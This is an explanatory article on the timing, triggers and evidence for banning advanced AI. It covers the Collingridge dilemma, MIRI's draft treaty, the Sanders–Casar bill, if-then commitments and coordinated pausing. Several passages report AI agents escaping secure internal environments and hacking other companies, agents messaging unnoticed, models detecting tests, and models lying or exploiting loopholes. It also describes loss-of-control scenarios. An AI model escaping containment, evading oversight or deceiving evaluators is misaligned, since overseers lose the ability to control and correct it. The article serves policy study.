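# When to prohibit the development of dangerous advanced AI: timing, triggers and evidence

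## What would be prohibited, and what a trigger is

A prohibition on developing advanced artificial intelligence would make it illegal for anyone to build certain AI systems, whatever their intended use. The debate concerns two overlapping groups of systems. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal drafts define it differently. The feared dangers include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.

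People disagree about whether these dangers could justify a ban at all, but much of the argument is about when a government could legitimately impose one, what evidence it would need, and whether that evidence would be available early enough for a ban to work.

### Making a frontier model

Leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A model gets its skills from training rather than from hand-written code. Developers feed the network very large amounts of text, images and other data, and a training program adjusts the connections to reduce the network's errors. The resulting connection strengths, called the model's *weights*, are stored as a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy.

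Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of developing an AI model in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Developers first collect and filter the data. They then pre-train the model to give it broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser or content filters, and put it to use. Running a trained model is called *inference* and takes far fewer chips than training.

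The effort of training a model is usually measured by *training compute*, the number of calculations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Many proposals for controlling AI start with controls on chips because few organisations can pay for this much computing and a data centre full of chips is hard to hide.

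Training compute has become a less complete guide to a model's capability, however. Bengio and colleagues explain that more of the recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is known as *algorithmic progress*. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot on its own produce the world's most capable model, but it does make reproducing a capability much cheaper than developing it the first time.

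### Stages at which a rule can apply

A government could intervene at the stage of research, training, internal use or release.

A rule on research would restrict work on particular methods or the publication of results. It would apply at the earliest stage of development and be the hardest to check, since pursuing a promising idea takes little equipment. A rule on training could cap the compute used in a training run or require permission for large runs. Internal use begins when a company runs the finished model for its own purposes, such as writing code or doing AI research. Outsiders see little of this stage, although companies' internal systems can be more capable than anything they sell. At release, a company can offer the model through an online service, which lets it withdraw the model later, or make the weights available for download, after which nobody can recall the model.

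Most early AI policy dealt with release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that this is too late. Tests before release can miss dangers that appear only in use, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Someone could also steal or accidentally leak a model that failed its tests and was never released. When the think tank wrote this, it had little evidence beyond the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model. Its argument has since gained support from incidents involving systems that a rule applying only at release would not have covered. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, describe how agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and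 hacked into other companies.

If the rule applies before training, there is no model to test yet, so the government must act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

### Bans, moratoria, licences and bans on uses

A *prohibition*, or ban, is a rule that something may not be developed, with no fixed end. A *moratorium*, or pause, is a similar rule that is meant to end at a date or when some condition is met. In practice, a pause until scientists can show that superintelligence is safe will last as long as a ban if they never manage to show it.

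Under a licensing system, development is unlawful unless the authority grants a permit. The authority can attach conditions, refuse a particular project or withdraw its consent. American export-control law works this way for some software, which a company may not supply abroad without a licence, whatever its intentions.

A ban on uses forbids people to sell or use a system for certain purposes, but it remains legal to develop the underlying capability.

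### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act shows the difference. Article 5 originally listed eight prohibited practices, including manipulative techniques that cause harm, scoring people by their social behaviour, predicting crime from personality alone, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, added prohibitions on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These additions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

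None of the ten entries prohibits building a capability. An explanatory passage in the amending law says that the new prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images and video. The Act as a whole has the same limit. Article 2, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Internal use is less clear-cut, because the Act counts first supply "for own use" in the EU as putting a system into service. The Act may therefore cover a developer that runs a finished system in-house, but not one that is still training it.

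In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to share information about risks, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to produce similar frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time also requires annual independent audits from 2028 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", Morrison Foerster, July 2026). These laws impose duties on companies that continue to build models, but neither they nor the EU Act prohibits training a model because of what it would be able to do.

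The US federal government has also intervened case by case, at the release stage. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. Earlier, the government had directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

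### The parts of a trigger

A *trigger* is an observation or event, defined in advance, that brings a restriction into force. A complete definition specifies what to measure, the threshold, who decides whether a model has reached it, what happens if it has, and how the restriction ends.

AI companies have written triggers for themselves, usually called "if-then commitments". The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has most of the parts of a trigger. OpenAI measures a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. The top level, "Critical", applies to a model that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is to halt further development until safeguards and security controls meet a matching standard. OpenAI itself decides whether the model has reached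 the level and whether the standard has been met. A legal trigger would need the same parts, but a public authority would make at least some of the decisions.

The hardest choice is what to measure. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post, explains why a ban fails if it is defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent, such as human extinction (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level ability or more). If only the catastrophe can prove that a system was prohibited, the proof comes too late for anyone to enforce the ban. The post recommends measurable precursors instead, like the arms control thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is looser than the post suggests, since the kilogram figures are reference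 amounts for inspectors and the missile figures come from an export guideline, so none of them is a ban in itself. They do show that states can agree on numbers well short of the disaster.

For AI, the main candidates for a trigger are training compute and capability. An inspector can count compute before the model exists, but two models trained with equal compute may differ greatly in what they can do. A *capability evaluation*, which tests what a model can do and especially whether it has dangerous abilities, measures the danger more directly. However, it requires a model to test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation may miss an ability that the model has. The lawyer's post argues for capability triggers, such as a system's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help. It warns that companies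 would stay just under any compute limit while still building the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent. Companies can also arrange their work to stay just under the threshold of a capability test. An incident could also serve as a trigger, and one that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe is called a *warning shot*.

The trigger level depends on whether danger or safety must be proven. A government could restrict a model once tests show it is dangerous, or as soon as the developer cannot show it is safe. Several companies followed the second standard in 2025, when they applied their stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. This standard produces more *false alarms* (restrictions where there was no danger), while requiring proof of danger produces more *missed alarms* (dangers that are not restricted in time). Some companies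 also test for a capability level below the one that worries them, since a model may improve between tests.

Current practice offers little guidance on who decides. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. The White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 but, as Hiscott and colleagues report, did not publish it. An unpublished standard may still guide officials, but neither the public nor a rival government asked to adopt the same limit can check a decision against it.

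The consequence of a trigger can range from tighter security to a pause in development or the deletion of the weights. Ending a prohibition on a set date is simple, but the date has no connection with the danger. The prohibition could instead end when a condition related to the danger is met, though this leaves open who certifies that it has been.

### Three moments and two dilemmas

How useful a trigger is depends on the order in which three things happen. Call the moment when the danger becomes real *D*: somebody has a model that could do catastrophic harm. Call *E* the moment when the evidence convinces the people who have the power to act. And call *N* the *point of no return*, after which a ban could no longer be enforced because the means of building such models have spread too far. Between conviction and a working ban there is also a delay, *L*, for drafting, negotiation and the setting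 up of inspections. A ban that waits for evidence prevents the danger only if

*E* + *L* < *D* and *E* + *L* < *N*.

If the ban arrives after *D* but before *N*, it can still stop further development, though people will have lived with the danger and may have been harmed by it. If it arrives after *N*, it fails, however good the evidence is. The delay is long, since major legislation typically takes years while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand can shorten *L*, because the argument over what to do is finished before the evidence comes in. None of the three is a sharp instant in reality. Evidence that persuades a researcher may not persuade a parliament, and enforcement would probably weaken gradually.

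The conflict between *E* and *N* is an old one in the study of technology. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. He wrote that the consequences of a technology "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that they become clear only once people have built the technology into products, deployed it widely and come to depend on it, and by then it is hard to change. AI is also hard to control late because weights can be copied and methods published.

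Collingridge did not think the dilemma was inescapable. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticised it and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. The paper also identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. For AI, the assumption about knowledge is the most open to challenge, because developers can test a model before anyone outside has used it and so gather some of the evidence before wide adoption. It is uncertain how much they can learn this way, because test results have been an unreliable guide to behaviour in the world.

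Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the *evidence dilemma*. Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The risk of acting early is close to the one Collingridge described, but the risk of waiting is different. He was concerned with losing control over a technology, whereas the evidence dilemma is about harm that occurs before the evidence is conclusive. In the terms above, Collingridge set *E* against *N*, while Bengio and colleagues set *E* against *D*. A government could avoid one of these problems and still face the other. The report recommends no policy. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so its account of what models can do is out of date, but the dilemma does not depend on that account.

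### Four positions

Supporters of an immediate ban argue that the case for one is already strong enough, or that waiting for a stronger case risks missing the last chance to enforce a ban. Others would agree on a ban's terms and trigger in advance, and let development continue until the specified observation brings the ban into force. A more selective approach would keep development generally lawful but give governments the power to block or slow particular models. Opponents of prohibition would keep advanced AI development lawful and deal with its harms by other means.

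## The case for a ban now

Supporters of an immediate ban expect convincing evidence of the danger to arrive too late. They think the first conclusive proof that an AI system can overpower humanity may be the catastrophe itself. The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to accept the same conclusion.

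### The argument step by step

MIRI's governance researchers turned the argument into a policy proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot set a model's goals directly. Training adjusts billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read from those numbers how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it.
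2. Nobody can say in advance which system will be dangerous, because no reliable method predicts when a model will acquire a given ability.
3. A dangerous system cannot be recalled. People can copy its weights and run them on far fewer chips than training required, and a capable enough system could act against attempts to stop it.
4. The loss would be total. Societies usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents, but nobody could learn from this one.
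5. Governments must therefore forbid such a system before anyone builds it, which means before anyone can prove that it is dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as the expected result, but the case for a ban does not require that much confidence. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance would be enough, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions that can't be checked against past cases, but they show that the fear is common among people who work in the field.

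The fourth step explains why a government might prohibit this technology when it would only regulate another, but not why it should act now. Even with everyone's survival at stake, development could continue up to the last safe system and stop there if inspectors could recognise that system. The case for acting now rests mostly on the second step, the claim that nobody can tell in advance which system is the dangerous one.

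If nobody knows how close the danger is, it may also be decades away, and a ban today would then give up years of medical and economic benefits for little gain in safety. MIRI argues that banning too late is the worse error, because governments can lift a premature ban but cannot undo extinction. This holds only if governments would lift the ban once the danger had passed, so the conditions for ending it matter almost as much as the reasons for imposing it.

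### Why MIRI rejects waiting

Scher and colleagues give three reasons against preparing a ban but waiting to use it until the danger is clearer. The first is again that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a government that plans to stop development just before then may act too late.

The second argument is that a late ban would have to control more. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors need only prevent large training runs. Once one exists, they must also control inference, which happens in many more places and requires much more invasive supervision. A model that can do AI research is a particular problem because it could offset limits on hardware by finding more efficient methods.

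Third, waiting lets more chips spread around the world and gives states time to build secret data centres. Better algorithms also make any fixed compute limit less effective each year.

The second reason has gained force since MIRI published its draft. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that made the estimate, attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate supports MIRI's warning about delay but also weakens MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but a ban that mainly limits training may already be less adequate.

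ControlAI's case relies more on how institutions behave. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post written with Miotti, uses OpenAI as an example. In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding whether a model had reached such a level. This is good evidence against letting companies run their own triggers, but weaker evidence against a trigger run by a public authority with its own inspectors.

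Another objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve it, and more capable ones may not be safe to rely on. Some later evidence counts against this reply. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, and the best of the agents' methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, researchers could already measure those failures. MIRI is mainly worried about failures that appear only in much more capable systems, when there may be no chance to correct them.

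### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which opposes the statement, put the number of signatures at over 30,000. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

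The first condition places the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The second would keep the prohibition in force even after a technical solution if the public still did not want the technology. Neither is precise enough for a statute, which would have to specify who measures the consensus and how much public support counts as strong. Scientists might also struggle to agree that a system is safe when the law forbids building one to study, because they would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker models.

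### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues present their November 2025 draft as one way to implement such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Both countries are essential because they have most of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

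The agreement would sort new training runs by the compute they use:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer needs approval and the authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, training needs neither approval nor monitoring.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training runs for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that these runs used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP respectively. They admit that they do not know what scale of training is dangerous, and they chose a cautious limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could continue to use existing models, so the agreement is closer to a freeze on capability than to a ban on AI.

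To enforce the limits, coalition states would need to know where the chips are. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later handle some of the monitoring.

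Chip controls would not stop developers from making AI more capable through better algorithms, so the agreement would also restrict research. It would prohibit work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these ones as unavoidable.

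The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against states that stay outside the agreement or break its rules. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt or impede a state's AI project, and Article XII of the draft deals with the use of force. These measures follow from the premise that a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. The agreement would therefore carry a risk of conflict from the start, and the coalition would need very good intelligence before it acted.

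The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- alignment researchers have a record of success over several years;
- experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

Governments could add conditions on unemployment or concentration of power. The authors expect the halt may last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They concede that the agreement might fail before its conditions are met. Leaders who suspected a secret project would then have to choose between keeping to the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

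Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks, including lost benefits, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

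In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent incidents, including one at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause or halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That complaint is now partly out of date. OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) describes a pause in training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

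The American bill would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. This limit is ten times the one in the MIRI agreement, so a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's could continue under the bill's pause but not under the agreement.

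The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. If a president who opposed the law left the department understaffed, a pause intended to be short could last for years without anyone deciding to extend it.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on international agreements.

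The international part is essential by MIRI's reasoning, since a halt in one country would gain only months. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill partly because it is unilateral. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants an AI agency, but he thinks a permanent ban goes too far. Casar responded to objections to a domestic pause without an international agreement by saying that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). This is a fair point about voluntary commitments, but it does not address what foreign developers would do during the pause.

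### Where the bills stand

The Sanders–Casar bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of becoming law before it lapses at the end of this Congress in early January 2027. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass under Republican control. President Trump opposes international control of AI and describes superintelligence as a race to be won. Before the November elections, the news site Forkast noted that the bill had no cosponsors and called it a legislative marker rather than a near-term threat to the industry.

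In November, Casar proposed a narrower successor for the new Congress, a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then speeds up that research further. He believes the bill could attract some Republican support.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has brought forward a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to the same growing fear that powerful systems are escaping human control. Sobel's bill has not become law either. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time, and the government has refused to support a ban.

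Another American proposal would have the government gather evidence before deciding on restrictions. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket's summary, the programme would help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and propose options for oversight, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Supporters of an immediate ban would object that such a programme might identify a dangerous system only after a company had built it.

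### Defining superintelligence in law

A criminal law must specify which systems developers may not build. The first summary of the American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two tests. A system would count as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

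The first test would very probably cover the leading models of December 2026. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) found in "TheoPhysEval" that Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The definition requires a system only to match humans, and only on a broad range of tasks, so a model could meet it despite some weaknesses. It also does not specify whether "human" means an expert or an average adult. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reported one such weakness in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on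 TASTE", where a newer version of Astra did worse than guessing when it had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals.

The sponsors tightened the wording before introducing the bill. According to Stan, a system must now beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Whether today's models do so depends on how a court would divide thinking into domains, and no agreed list exists. A count based on exams and programming problems could give a different answer from one based on whole occupations.

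The change may make little practical difference, because the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The traits include the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, and "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' press release said that current models can hack into computers and automate research. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

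The bill would therefore probably apply to leading models as soon as it became law. Because it covers possession as well as development, it could criminalize keeping models that companies already use, whereas the MIRI agreement would allow this.

Reason objects to this breadth and to the bill's vagueness. The phrase "could lead to" has no clear limit, and the text mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer could go to prison after misjudging an unclear boundary. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, also declined to endorse the ban and asked for a "more measured approach".

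When Casar introduced the bill in September, he said it would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reported, and he welcomed the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. He also highlighted the bill's ban on precursor traits. That ban has a sound purpose, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late. But his remarks did not explain how a useful general model of December 2026 could avoid all six traits.

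A narrower definition would not solve the problem by itself. The October 2025 statement concerns systems that outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which excludes today's models but leaves inspectors with nothing to enforce until such a system exists. MIRI's draft instead uses compute as its main legal limit, which is easier to check but only a rough measure of danger. Casar's skinny bill would also need a limit, because AI companies already use their models throughout their research, and a law against recursive self-improvement would have to specify how much of that work a model may do.

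## The case for a ban that starts at an agreed trigger

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. Suppose one person expects that within a year an AI model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another expects that no model ever will. Both can support a rule that forbids keeping such a model without strong safeguards. The first expects the rule to apply soon, and the second expects it to require little more than testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, made this argument in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

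### Reasons to agree in advance

A trigger tied to a dangerous ability should produce fewer false alarms than an immediate ban. MIRI's compute limit would stop every training run above it, including runs that would have produced harmless models. Under a conditional rule, development continues unless someone observes the dangerous ability. The drawback is a greater risk of missing a dangerous model, because a developer has to build one, or come close to it, before the rule applies. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive. They also think it crucial not to miss a dangerous model, and they leave open how to balance these two concerns.

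Conditional rules also attract wider support. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The sample was small, and the wording let each respondent decide what counts as sufficient, which they would disagree about. Governments may also find a conditional treaty easier to sign, since a government that doubts any model will reach the trigger gives up little by signing. But that doubt also makes the treaty fragile, because a government that never expected to stop may look for a way out once a model reaches the trigger.

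The third reason is that people commit before they are under pressure to continue. By the time a company discovers a dangerous ability, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model, and its government may see a military advantage in it. If the rule is already in place, the company can plan for a pause. For example, Alaga and Schuett mention keeping other projects ready to use the idle chips and not promising release dates.

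### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's formula is that if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are ready. He calls the capability a "tripwire".

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would have to pause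 development at the first signs that a model was nearing the tripwire, and could resume once the safeguards were ready.

Nobody can run the ideal test, which would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Developers could instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for the model to learn where advice helps most. Most actual tests are simpler, such as questions about biology. A poor score suggests the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score does not prove the model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once a model seems close to the tripwire. Whether tests are reliable enough to support such a rule is a separate question.

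At first the developer decides whether a model has reached the tripwire, ideally with oversight from its board and outside auditors. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run. He imagined that governments could start writing proven commitments into law about two years after the Carnegie Endowment published his primer, or roughly now. American state laws have begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but they let the companies choose their own tripwires.

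The method does not suit every risk. Karnofsky thinks that harms that build up through many small incidents may need a response as they appear, rather than a commitment made beforehand. Karnofsky (2024) discussed the choice of other tripwires in a follow-up paper that December.

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then commitment binds one developer. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would bind all frontier developers, so that a dangerous result at one company also stops similar work at the others. In their terms, a model "fails" a test when it shows the dangerous ability. The scheme has five steps:

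1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or manipulating people.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who pause their work on similar models too.
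4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that a model must pass harder and more varied tests before work restarts. They define neither threshold. They also leave open what makes two models "similar", which determines how widely a pause would apply. If all large language models count as similar, one failed test could halt the whole industry.

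Who decides when to pause and resume depends on how binding the scheme is. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself under public pressure. In a second version, the developers sign a contract, an outside party runs the tests, and the developers decide together when to resume. In a third, they all hire the same auditor, who runs the tests, announces the pause and gives permission to resume. In the last, the law requires testing and pausing, and a regulator decides, advised by the auditor. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is the best compromise between what is desirable and what is achievable, but that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

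They acknowledge several weaknesses. An agreement among competitors to stop work may violate American and European antitrust law, and a company might break its contract and pay the penalty. A leading developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a developer that has fallen behind could do so to catch up. Researchers might also keep improving their methods during the pause, which could cause a sudden jump in capability when large training runs resume.

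Alaga and Schuett had no empirical evidence for the benefits when they wrote. The closest real case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. The pauses show that leading companies can stop some work at about the same time. They give little evidence about whether a coordinated scheme would hold, because OpenAI, at least, set its own terms for stopping and restarting.

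### Treaties with a conditional halt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023. Most use training compute to decide which models need oversight, but their thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may build models. A few include bans. One would ban all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another would ban development that poses an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

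Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend, national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to more than its public interface. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states that had signed would have to make sure its development stopped. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

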